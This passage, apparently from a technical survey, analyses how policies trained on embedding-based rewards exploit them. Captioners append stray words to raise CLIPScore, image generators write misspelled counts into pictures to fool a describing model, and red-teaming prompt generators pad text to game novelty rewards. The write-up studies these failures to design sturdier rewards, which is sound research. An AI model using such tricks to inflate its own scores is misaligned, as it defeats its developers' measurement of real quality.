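CLIP and similar encoders can score a caption against its picture, or a generated picture against its prompt, without a human-written reference. Policies trained on these scores provide some of the clearest examples of exploitation, such as captions that end in strings of stray words and pictures with the answer written on them.

### What a shared space does to the score

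CLIP's contrastive training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to others, and the two usually aren't close in absolute terms. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human captions, and its captions had an average CLIPScore of 0.758. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5, so the average cosine was about 0.30, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

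Image and text embeddings cluster in separate regions of the embedding space. Weixin Liang and co-authors named this the modality gap in 2022 and found it even in untrained encoders. Because of the gap, an image can have a higher cosine similarity with an unrelated image than with a caption that describes it perfectly.

Correct captions also score only slightly higher than wrong ones, and GRPO would magnify these differences. The differences are probably small because CLIP's temperature is low, about the same as E5's.

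The main consequence for a reward is that other texts can outscore a good caption. No text can outscore a reference text under its own similarity reward, but when the target is an image, a perfect caption might score only 0.30, and any text that scores 0.35 beats it. The algebra of the mean direction suggests how large this margin could be. If unrelated images had an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, a text at their mean direction (if one exists) would have an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.25}=0.50$ with them, far above a real caption's score, even though it described nothing.

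CLIP also recognizes text inside images. It was trained on images from the web, many of which contain writing that matches the caption. Gabriel Goh and co-authors showed in 2021 that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" on it. An image generator could therefore raise its CLIP score by writing the name of the requested object in the image instead of drawing the object.

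### Captions that end in stray words

Cho and colleagues wanted captions with more detail than the usual human ones, which tend to name only the most obvious objects. They first trained a captioner for 15 epochs to imitate human captions of everyday photographs, then for 25 epochs on a reward. For each image, the training compared the reward of a caption found by beam search with that of the model's single most predictable caption:

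$$\big(R(\hat c_{\text{beam}})-R(\hat c_{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla\log P(\hat c_{\text{beam}}\mid \text{image}).$$

The formula has no KL penalty and no likelihood term, so nothing held the captioner near ordinary English.

The table compares several rewards. CIDEr, an older captioning score, counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives rarer sequences more weight. The last column shows how often a search with the caption ranked the right image first.

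| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Under the CLIPScore reward, the average cosine rose from 0.30 to 0.34 and CIDEr fell by 90%. The captions were plainly defective. One for a picture of parked planes ended "terminal window motion position area motionn", and one for a man cycling past a train ended "motion stance ear stance". A low CIDEr alone wouldn't prove that the captions were bad, because a caption also loses points for mentioning a detail the human writers left out.

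The same few words, such as "motion", "stance", "area" and "ear", appear at the end of captions for boats, elephants and bicycles. They may bring a caption's embedding closer to those of images in general, much as "lucrarea" brought guesses closer to the hidden prompts in the Kaggle contest. Appending them to human captions and scoring the results against random images would test this. The words might also just fill the space left after the captioner has described the image, without lowering the score, since CLIPScore has no penalty for length.

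The retrieval result is well above that of human captions, which ranked the right image first only 29.5% of the time. Words that raised the similarity to every image equally wouldn't change the ranking, so the generated captions must have contained information that distinguishes one image from another. But the search used CLIP ViT-B/32, the same encoder that computed the CLIPScores, so part of the gain may come from details that only this encoder associates with the image.

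Cho and colleagues also had five people describe each of 1,000 images in detail, then measured what share of the words in those descriptions appeared in the model's captions. For phrases about the background, this share rose from 11.6% after imitation to 20.8% under the CLIPScore reward. This is better evidence of real detail because it doesn't depend on CLIP. But the measure favors long captions, because it doesn't penalize extra words and the published code counts a word as present even when its letters occur inside a longer word.

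Mixing CIDEr with CLIPScore kept the captions close to human wording but lost nearly all the retrieval gain. CIDEr probably varies more than CLIPScore from caption to caption. If so, it would dominate the combined reward, as the readability score did in the translation runs of Ichihara and colleagues.

### The grammar head

To repair the captions without using human references in the reward, Cho and colleagues taught CLIP's text encoder to recognise damaged sentences. They took human captions and applied one of five random changes to each:

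- repeating a run of up to three words
- removing such a run
- inserting up to three random words
- replacing up to three words with random ones
- shuffling the whole caption.

A small two-layer network, the grammar head, reads the caption's CLIP embedding and outputs a probability $g(c)$ that the caption is undamaged. Cho and colleagues trained the head and the text encoder together, adding the grammar loss to CLIP's usual contrastive loss, and left the image encoder unchanged. The new reward was

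$$R=2\,\text{CLIPScore}+g(c).$$

A caption can gain up to 1 in reward by becoming grammatical. The two runs' final CLIPScores differ by 0.067, or only about 0.13 after doubling, so the stray words no longer increased the total reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and retrieval stayed well above the level reached with human captions. The recovery can't be attributed to the grammar head alone, because the contrastive training on human captions also changed the encoder that computes the similarity.

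Human judges compared the repaired captions with those of other models on 50 images, with ten judges per image. They preferred the repaired captions 51.0% of the time and the CIDEr-trained captions 30.8% of the time. The repaired captions also beat those from plain imitation by 49.0% to 41.8%, but that lead of 36 votes out of 500 could easily be chance. The judges did not rate captions from the plain CLIPScore reward.

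The grammar head checks a caption's form but can't check whether the caption is accurate. With it, the captioner described a lone zebra as "standing together" and a cyclist as "walking on a bike". Both phrases would pass a test for repeated, missing or random words.

### Training the encoder on the policy's own mistakes

In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) took their bad examples from captioners that had already exploited a reward. They trained one captioner on CLIPScore and another on PAC-S, the same kind of score computed with a CLIP model fine-tuned on cleaner captions. In both cases they used the version of the score that also compares the output with human captions. Each captioner then described the training images, so every image had one human caption and two faulty ones.

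Next they fine-tuned CLIP on batches of $N$ images and $3N$ captions. For each image, they trained the encoder to pick the right human caption from all $3N$, including the faulty captions for that image. They then froze this encoder, called Self-Cap, and used it to reward a captioner. The table shows the results for captioners that use CLIP ViT-B/32 as their image encoder.

| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
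|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 |

The plain CLIPScore reward did even more damage here than in Cho and colleagues' run. A better captioner, with a stronger image encoder, started at a CIDEr of 126.6 but also fell to 1.1.

Self-Cap is a form of the adversarial training that Song and colleagues had proposed for text encoders but not tried. It removed most of the repetition. Some of the remaining repetition may be harmless, because longer captions naturally repeat words such as "a". Nobody collected the new captioner's mistakes and retrained the encoder a second time to see whether the remaining gap would close.

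Results depended heavily on the source of the bad examples. Randomly damaged human captions gave a CIDEr of 41.2, about half the 81.4 from mistakes made by captioners that exploited the reward. Combining all three kinds of bad example gave 60.4, so adding the artificial damage made the reward worse. The artificial errors probably differ from those a policy makes when it optimizes the score. Artificial damage did work well for Cho and colleagues, who used it to train a separate grammar head. With the same image encoder, their captioner reached a CIDEr of 71.0, close to Self-Cap's 72.0, and repeated itself slightly less.

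Moratelli and colleagues also tested their captioners on other image collections. On nocaps, which contains kinds of object missing from the training images, the captioner rewarded with CLIPScore had a CLIPScore of 0.754 and a CIDEr score of 9.8, while Self-Cap had 0.751 and 46.3. The first captioner's advantage in CLIPScore had therefore nearly disappeared. On two other collections it kept a lead of about 0.03, so its stray words and repetitions also raised CLIPScore on some images from outside the training collection.

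### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treated each step as an action and gave one reward for the finished picture. To measure whether the picture matched its prompt, they had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe what was happening in it. The reward was the BERTScore recall of the prompt in that description.

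In the main test, the prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Training made the pictures match the prompts much better, and the improvement carried over to new animals and activities, such as a duck taking an exam. Before training, the generator had never produced a correct picture for some of the prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". It could learn these because it was also being trained on easier combinations.

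Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores are usually drawings in the generator's training data, which would make the style a side effect of learning the task. Their other suggestion is that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily, in which case training changed the style to suit the scorer. Training on the same prompts with a different model describing the images would help to distinguish these explanations.

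When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to exploit the reward by writing text in the picture that loosely resembled the number. One picture showed eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them. The text led LLaVA to describe six turtles, which matched the prompt.

The weakness is in how LLaVA processes images. It uses a CLIP encoder, which responds to writing in them, and BERTScore then correctly scored LLaVA's description as matching the prompt. Using CLIPScore directly as the reward could have the same problem. The generator learned to exploit this weakness from scores alone. It can easily produce misspelled writing, so such writing could have appeared in ordinary samples before the reward made it common.

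Detecting and covering text in the images before scoring would remove this exploit, but the scorer could then no longer evaluate images that are supposed to include a sign or a book title. A separate object detector could check the number of animals.

*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) trained the same generator with either CLIPScore or BERTScore as the reward, and recommends CLIPScore because the BERTScore version was unstable. It also used these two scores to evaluate the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of which reward is harder to exploit.

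### Preference-tuned encoders and oversaturated pictures

Some image rewards use a CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. One of these, HPSv2, still computes its score as the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the picture's. Such scorers remain in common use. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains generators on CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 (a newer version of HPSv2) and PickScore (another preference-tuned CLIP).

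In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with a version of GRPO, using eight pictures per prompt. The reward kept rising, but at around step 160 picture quality collapsed and colours became severely oversaturated. The table compares the original generator with one trained on HPSv2 and one trained on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIPScore. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether a picture meets specific demands of its prompt, and GenEval tests attributes such as the number, colour and position of objects.

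| Measure | Original | HPSv2 | HPSv2 and CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 58.77 | 61.81 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 | 64.85 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.61 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.25 |

Training on HPSv2 made the pictures follow their prompts less well, and the score on GenEval's counting test fell from 71.56 to 62.81. The three learned quality scores all rose, although none was part of the reward, so a designer who checked only these scores would have concluded that the run went well. PickScore and the aesthetic score are built on CLIP, as HPSv2 is, so they may share its bias toward vivid pictures.

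The aesthetic score is a simple example of how a preference can override the prompt. It is a linear function of the picture's CLIP embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, so it rewards the same embedding direction for every prompt. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. When Black and colleagues used this score as the reward, their generator switched from realistic pictures of animals to artistic drawings.

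Wang and colleagues attribute the HPSv2 collapse to GRPO magnifying small gaps between scores. They note that scores within a group varied less with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, and that problems appeared sooner with HPSv2. But the scorers also differ in other ways, and comparing only two can't isolate this effect. The magnification also can't explain why colours became more vivid under HPSv2 and pictures darker under UnifiedReward. Each scorer must have had its own bias, which GRPO could then have amplified by dividing by the spread of scores within a group.

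Training on win rates from a second model's comparisons avoided the collapse and raised the UniGenBench score to 69.46. Another run separated the effect of win rates from that of the new judge by turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the dark style but raised UniGenBench only from 63.62 to 64.32, so most of the improvement in that score came from the better judge. Converting scores to win rates keeps the order of the pictures but limits outliers, which may be why it helped. In a group of eight, the top picture's advantage is 1.53 with these win rates, whereas a single outlier could get 2.65 from raw scores.

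Adding CLIPScore to these pairwise comparisons did no obvious harm. It raised the UniGenBench score slightly further, to 70.02, and lowered the quality scores a little.

### Correcting the prompt's embedding

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, try to correct the bias in the embedding space. They observed that HPSv2.1 gives high scores to glossy, overly smooth pictures that people rate poorly. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of such a picture. Their method, D²-Align, replaces hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$ that shifts the prompt's embedding $e$:

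$$e_\pm=\frac{e\pm b}{\|e\pm b\|},\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad \omega>1 .$$

The reward is then the cosine between the picture's embedding and $\tilde e$. Training first adjusts $b$ to maximize this reward while the generator stays fixed, then adjusts the generator while $b$ stays fixed. Unlike GRPO, this method sends gradients back through the encoder to the generator.

The paper describes $b$ as a correction for the scorer's bias, but the formulas suggest a somewhat different explanation. For a small $b$ at right angles to $e$, the shifted embedding is approximately $e+(2\omega-1)b$. The first stage raises its average similarity to the untrained generator's pictures, and the easiest way to do that may be to move the prompt's embedding across the gap towards them. The second stage would then reward pictures for resembling the untrained generator's output as well as for matching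 the prompt. That would discourage drift into one glossy style, somewhat as a KL penalty does. Measuring the angle between $b$ and the mean embedding of the untrained generator's pictures would test this.

Chen, Hu and colleagues report that D²-Align produces better and more varied pictures than earlier methods, and that human evaluations support this. They built a set of 3,200 prompts to measure variety in faces, artistic styles, layouts and lighting, because a generator can lose variety while each picture still looks good.

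An ordinary KL penalty does little to prevent this loss of variety. If a style makes up 1% of the original generator's pictures, a policy that produces only that style has a KL divergence of just $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes DDRL, which reverses the divergence and measures it from real pictures, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing some kinds of real picture goes to zero, so the policy incurs a large penalty for dropping a style. Another method in the survey, GARDO, penalises pictures about which the reward model is uncertain, on the theory that exploits tend to be found there. That would fail where the reward model is confidently wrong, as it may be when it prefers glossy pictures.

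### Simulated robots scored by CLIP

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots using only CLIP as the reward. At each step, the reward was the cosine similarity between the current camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers judged that the humanoid learned five of eight poses. A trial counted as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

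| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

These results are the best evidence that a plain CLIP cosine can work as a reward. It may work here partly because the policy controls only the robot's joints. The policy can't write words in the image or change the colours, and the physics limits the poses it can reach, so it has far fewer ways to produce an odd picture than an image generator.

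The failures suggest that the encoder gave high scores to the wrong poses. For each task, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. For crossed arms, that policy never succeeded. They suspect that CLIP can't tell a robot with crossed arms from one that is standing normally, in which case standing would earn nearly the full reward. The failure to stand on one leg is weaker evidence, because the robot's round feet may make the pose impossible. Without the reward curves, it isn't clear whether the reward rose as the robots settled into the wrong pose, which would be exploitation, or was flat from the start and gave them no signal to learn from.

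The look of the scene greatly affected the success rate. With the simulator's standard graphics and a camera that follows the robot, kneeling succeeded in 36% of trials. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera looking slightly down raised it to 100%. The standard camera can make some poses impossible to judge. More generally, any two poses that look alike from a single camera's position get the same reward, and a policy could settle on whichever is easier to reach. Scoring the robot from a second angle would be an easy way to check for this.

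Encoder size mattered even more. The robot learned to kneel in 100% of trials when the largest of four CLIP models supplied the reward, and in none with the three smaller models. Yet the reward's agreement with human labels on a fixed set of kneeling and non-kneeling images improved smoothly with encoder size. A designer couldn't have predicted from those labelled images which encoder would be good enough. A policy can also find poses that nobody thought to include in such a test set.

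### Projecting onto the line from baseline to goal

Rocamonde and colleagues also propose a correction that uses a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the camera image, all scaled to length one. The method moves $s$ part of the way towards the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$ and then measures its distance from the goal:

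$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\|^2 .$$

To see what this does, split the difference between $s$ and $g$ into a part of length $x$ along the line and a part $p$ at right angles to it. The reward becomes

$$R=1-\tfrac12\big(x^2+(1-\alpha)^2\|p\|^2\big).$$

With $\alpha=0$, the reward is the ordinary cosine. With $\alpha=0.5$, changes at right angles to the line count a quarter as much, which reduces the influence of details unrelated to the difference between the two sentences, such as the background. With $\alpha=1$, those changes don't count at all, and the reward depends only on how much more similar the image is to the goal than to the baseline.

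With full projection ($\alpha = 1$), the method resembles the baseline subtraction in Pappone and colleagues' exam runs, except that its reward has a peak, while theirs keeps rising as a policy moves past the reference. If the goal and baseline have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, the reward is highest when the image's similarity to the goal exceeds its similarity to the baseline by exactly 0.10, and any larger difference lowers it. But a policy can exploit full projection in another way, because an image can have the right difference and otherwise look nothing like the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than 0 or 1.

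The evidence for projection comes mainly from a simple task in which a car must climb a hill. With realistic textures and projection, the reward rose steadily towards the top, and the policy learned the task for most values of $\alpha$, whereas it never learned the task with the standard graphics. For the kneeling humanoid, projection improved agreement with the human labels, especially for the smaller encoders. But all the success rates in the table above come from runs without projection, and kneeling had already reached 100%, so projection could not have raised its success rate.

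None of these experiments was designed to measure how long a policy can train on a CLIP reward before the reward becomes unreliable. *VLM-RM: Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, a post about the project, leaves open how reward hacking depends on the size of the encoder and on how hard the policy optimises. The crossed-arms task would be a good first test, since a larger encoder could either help the policy learn the pose or just give a higher reward for standing still.

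## Training runs rewarded for novelty, distance or norm

A novelty reward rises as an output moves away from a set of other texts in almost any direction, so it places few limits on what the output contains. Policies trained on such rewards have padded their outputs with arbitrary text or cut their answers to a single line.

### A memory of earlier outputs

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to write test prompts that expose unsafe behaviour in other language models. A policy rewarded only for success kept writing similar prompts, so they added two novelty terms. One penalises word sequences that an output $y$ shares with earlier outputs. The other penalises similar embeddings, and the paper gives it as

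$$B(y)=-\sum_{z\in M}\frac{f(y)\cdot f(z)}{\|f(y)\|^2\,\|f(z)\|^2},$$

where the memory $M$ holds everything the policy has written during training. The squares are probably a misprint, since cosine similarity divides by the plain norms. Taken literally, with an encoder that doesn't normalise its vectors, the formula would let a policy shrink the penalty by lengthening its output's vector. The paper also describes the term as bounded, so the code presumably averages over the memory instead of summing.

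Averaging makes the term slow to react to repetition late in training. Suppose the memory holds 50,000 prompts and the policy finds a string whose embedding is at right angles to all of theirs. After the policy has written that string 1,000 times, its average similarity to the memory is only 0.02. If the reward used the highest similarity instead, the second copy would earn nothing for novelty. The word-sequence term detects these repeats, because an exact copy matches completely however large the memory is. Hong and colleagues got the most diverse prompts by combining both terms with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less predictable.

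*DiveR-CT* (2024), a later method for the same task, reports that semantic novelty rewards that use a memory encourage diversity at first but work less well as training goes on. Averaging over a growing memory could be one cause.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 helped keep the prompts natural. When the prompts were meant to look like user instructions, a classifier also penalised random characters, word salad and bad grammar. Every method satisfied the classifier easily. The published ablations vary the novelty terms, the entropy bonus and the KL weight but not the classifier, so they don't show whether the novelty terms would have led to gibberish without the classifier.

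Hong and colleagues also measured diversity with the same two kinds of score that they used as rewards, so a policy that exploited the scores would have looked diverse.

### Padding, and separating style from content

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues as a baseline for a similar task at OpenAI. The baseline's prompts scored as more diverse than those of a policy with no novelty reward, but they were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

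Researchers trained a policy to make several attempts in a row at the same goal. Each attempt after the first earns a reward of one minus its highest cosine similarity to an earlier attempt. They found that the policy could easily increase this reward by adding arbitrary text, which changes the embedding without changing the approach. To discourage this, they added a length penalty, which also favours the short prompts they wanted.

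A further problem was that prompts with different subjects often followed the same pattern. To reward differences in style, Beutel and colleagues removed the content from the embeddings first. They took the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch and computed a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q$, that span the same space. The style part of an embedding $e$ is what remains after projecting onto that space:

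$$e_{\text{style}}=e-QQ^{\top}e .$$

Suppose each embedding is 0.8 times a unit content vector plus 0.6 times a unit style vector, and that different content and style vectors are all at right angles to one another. Two prompts with different content and the same style then have a cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.64, while two with the same content and different styles have a distance of 0.36. The plain reward therefore favours changing the content. After the projection, the first distance is 0 and the second is 1.

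The projection also removes the goals' mean direction, because the average of a set of vectors always lies in the space they span. This should reduce the high baseline similarity of an anisotropic encoder. But the method depends on the batch size. If the embeddings have 768 dimensions, 768 sufficiently varied goals would span the whole space and leave nothing to compare. In a smaller batch, the remainder includes everything the goals don't span, so padding and odd formatting can count as style.

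The table shows the average cosine distance between prompts in one of the two tasks, for whole embeddings and for their style parts.

| Training | Whole embedding | Style part |
|---|---|---|
| None (one example in the prompt) | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate reward for each goal, no novelty reward | 0.11 | 0.31 |
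| The same, plus novelty of the whole embedding | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus novelty of the style part | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Every trained policy was less diverse than the untrained model. The style reward raised style diversity the most, but results varied a lot between runs. In the second task, rewarding novelty of the whole embedding gave a style diversity of 0.50, compared with 0.56 without a novelty reward. These diversity figures come from the same kind of embedding score as the reward, so the only independent evidence is the researchers' reading of the prompts. They found that the style reward led the policy to change its text between attempts.

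### Greater distance, fewer ideas

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a policy exploiting an embedding novelty reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests, with a reward that multiplied a quality score by the answer's average cosine distance from the other answers in its group. A second version also rewarded deviation, the answer's distance from eight answers the model had written before training.

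To evaluate the models, they sampled 64 answers per prompt, switched to a different encoder from the one in training, and used a separate classifier to count the answers with distinct meanings. The table shows distances multiplied by 100.

| Reward | Distance between answers | Quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.3 | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| Quality × distance | 26.0 | 87.5 | 37.1 |
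| The same, plus deviation | 34.0 | 77.3 | 33.4 |

The first reward doubled the number of distinct answers and lowered quality only slightly, so embedding distance can be a useful signal. Adding deviation increased the distance further but lowered quality by ten points and also reduced the number of distinct answers. With groups of 64 instead of 8, deviation rose again, while quality fell to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers to 24.5.

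Scoring the outputs with a second encoder wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the distances between answers rose under both encoders even though the answers contained fewer distinct ideas.

The trained policy's very short answers may partly explain the deviation. Asked what a time traveller notices first, it wrote one line about neon and advertising, while the starting model wrote a full paragraph. Liu and Shu found that very short texts can cluster in a separate region of the embedding space, so a policy could move away from its earlier paragraphs just by being brief. Researchers could test this by cutting the starting model's answers to the same length and measuring how much of the deviation remains.

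### What GRPO does to a diversity bonus

GRPO also weakens some diversity rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved. When one answer is far from another, both earn the bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels part of this shared gain. In a group of two with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, distance $d$ and rewards $q_i(1+\lambda d)$, the first answer's advantage (before any division by the spread) is

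$$A_1=\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d).$$

Two equally good answers get an advantage of zero whether they are identical or completely different. If one answer is better, a larger distance only strengthens the push towards it. For a simple distance bonus added to the reward, a group of $K$ answers keeps a fraction

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of the bonus's proper weight. This is zero for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it never reaches a half. In an experiment with a reward based on distances between E5 embeddings, the answers in a group became more alike as the weight of the bonus rose.

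Deviation from a fixed set of texts depends only on the answer, so GRPO gives it full weight. This may be why deviation had so much influence in Albalak and colleagues' runs, though it doesn't explain why larger groups made the results worse.

Gao and colleagues propose crediting each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. This prevented the loss of diversity in their tests, but it would also restore the full incentive to exploit the encoder, so a designer who adopts it has more reason to check the outputs independently.

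### Alternatives to raw embedding distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The method replaces distance with a trained classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score times the share of other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning. The researchers wanted a measure that ignores differences in wording and runs faster than a large language model acting as judge. They didn't compare the classifier with raw embedding distance.

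The DARLING paper compared its method with a reward for four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the policy exploited this reward by switching language or by adding remarks about the problem's difficulty after its final answer. The reward required a correct answer, so this is an observed case of the digression loophole suggested by the algebra of novelty rewards. The average chance of solving a problem in one try was 22.5% with this reward, 23.4% with a reward for correctness alone and 26.9% with DARLING.

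DARLING still uses an embedding model as its mathematics classifier, but fine-tunes it on labelled pairs to teach it which variations to ignore. The labels don't make DARLING reliable, however. Its classifier for general requests agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs, and in Albalak and colleagues' runs DARLING produced long, heavily formatted answers. With deviation added to both rewards, DARLING still gave 16.4 answers per prompt that were distinct, of high quality and unlike the starting model's, compared with 7.6 for embedding distance.

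Albalak and colleagues reached 22.8 by keeping the answering model frozen. They trained a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, and rewarded the hints partly for the embedding distances between the resulting answers. The second model can change the answers only through its hints, which gives it fewer ways to produce odd text.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, measure diversity by shared word sequences and equations instead of embeddings. Their bonus can change how answers rank, although they present a theorem that it can't change which policy is best. The theorem relies on the bonus being a sum of step-by-step changes in diversity, but that sum leaves a bonus proportional to the finished answer's diversity. Their rule that only correct answers earn the bonus is the more practical safeguard.

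*GARDO* (2025), an image-generation method, multiplies a picture's advantage by its distance from the nearest other picture in the group, to amplify good pictures that are also unusual. A picture of exactly average quality gains nothing from being unusual, because its advantage is zero.

### Distance to a goal image

In robotics, a designer can supply a picture of the finished task and reward the robot for bringing the camera image closer to it in embedding space. Yecheng Jason Ma and co-authors (2022) trained an encoder called VIP for this purpose on videos of people doing everyday tasks. With $d_t$ the distance to the goal image at step $t$, the reward is $d_t-d_{t+1}$. Over an episode of $T$ steps these rewards add up to

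$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t-d_{t+1})=d_0-d_T,$$

so the robot can't collect extra reward by moving back and forth near the goal.

Ma and co-authors compared VIP with other frozen encoders, including R3M, which Suraj Nair and co-authors had trained on similar videos to help robots learn from demonstrations. R3M did much worse as a source of rewards. With VIP, the distance to the goal fell fairly smoothly during successful demonstrations, while with other encoders it often rose and fell. A robot that follows an uneven reward can get stuck before finishing the task, at a point where every small movement increases the distance.

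A goal image also records details that don't matter to the task. Suppose a robot has to open a door, and the squared distance to the goal is 1, of which 0.64 comes from the arm's position and 0.36 from the door. The robot can reduce the distance from 1 to 0.6 by putting its arm where the image shows it, without touching the door. If the arm has to move away from that position to reach the handle, the reward falls at first even though the movement is correct. Measuring the door's angle directly would show whether a rising reward reflects progress.

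### Unpredictable input

Random network distillation, introduced by Yuri Burda and co-authors in 2018, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It uses a frozen encoder $f$ with random weights and trains a second network $\hat f$ to predict the encoder's output on the states the agent visits. The reward is the prediction error,

$$R=\|\hat f(s)-f(s)\|^2 .$$

The error shrinks for states the agent has seen often, so the reward fades even though the encoder stays fixed.

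Random network distillation was partly a response to the "noisy TV" problem. Earlier curiosity methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting what it would see next. When researchers put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change channels at random, its exploration slowed sharply because the next picture was always hard to predict. Random network distillation removes this source of error because the second network only has to predict the encoder's output for the current picture. With a limited number of channels, it can learn them all. If the screen showed new random static every time, however, the reward would fade only if the network's predictions generalised from one pattern of static to another.

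Burda and co-authors also saw an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge keep interacting with dangerous objects after it had collected the points it could reliably get. For instance, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to survive, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep a high novelty reward.

A language policy can generate random strings, and the encoder determines whether they keep earning a novelty reward. If the encoder embeds all random strings in one region, the reward fades after a few of them, but if it spreads them out, the policy could earn the reward indefinitely.

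### Norm as a count of visits

Marlos Machado, Marc Bellemare and Michael Bowling, in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2020), deliberately use the norm of a learned vector to estimate how often an agent has visited a state. The successor representation $\psi(s)$ has one entry for each state $s'$, which gives the expected number of future visits to $s'$ when starting from $s$, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

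$$\psi(s)[s']=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s')\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Once the agent has learned this vector fully, its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every state, so their sum carries no information. During learning, the sum tends to be smaller for states the agent has rarely visited. Machado and co-authors analyse a version that estimates the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ as $n(s,s')/(n(s)+1)$, where $n$ counts visits and moves. The added 1 leaves some probability unassigned until there have been many visits. If the agent has visited every state $n$ times, the sum is

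$$\|\psi(s)\|_1=\frac{1}{1-\gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}} .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, this gives 1 before any visits, 1.9 after one, 6.9 after nine and 16.8 after 99, and it approaches 20 as visits increase. The agent's bonus is proportional to $1/\|\psi(s)\|$, so it shrinks with each visit to a state.

The inverse-norm bonus fades because the agent's own visits change the representation. A frozen text encoder gives a text the same norm however often the policy repeats it. Any link between norm and frequency comes from the encoder's training data, and it can be positive in one encoder and negative in another. Applying the bonus to frozen Word2Vec vectors could permanently reward words like "the", which have short vectors there.

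### The evidence on norm exploitation

None of the language-model runs described above used the raw norm of a frozen text encoder's embeddings or an unnormalised dot product as the reward. The claim that a trained policy would exploit the link between norm and word frequency is therefore based on derivation and measurement rather than on these runs.

The closest case is a bonus for exploration by Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They averaged the frozen starting model's hidden states over each answer to a mathematics problem, reduced the result to 32 or 128 numbers and subtracted the group's mean. With $h_i$ the resulting vector for answer $i$, the bonus is

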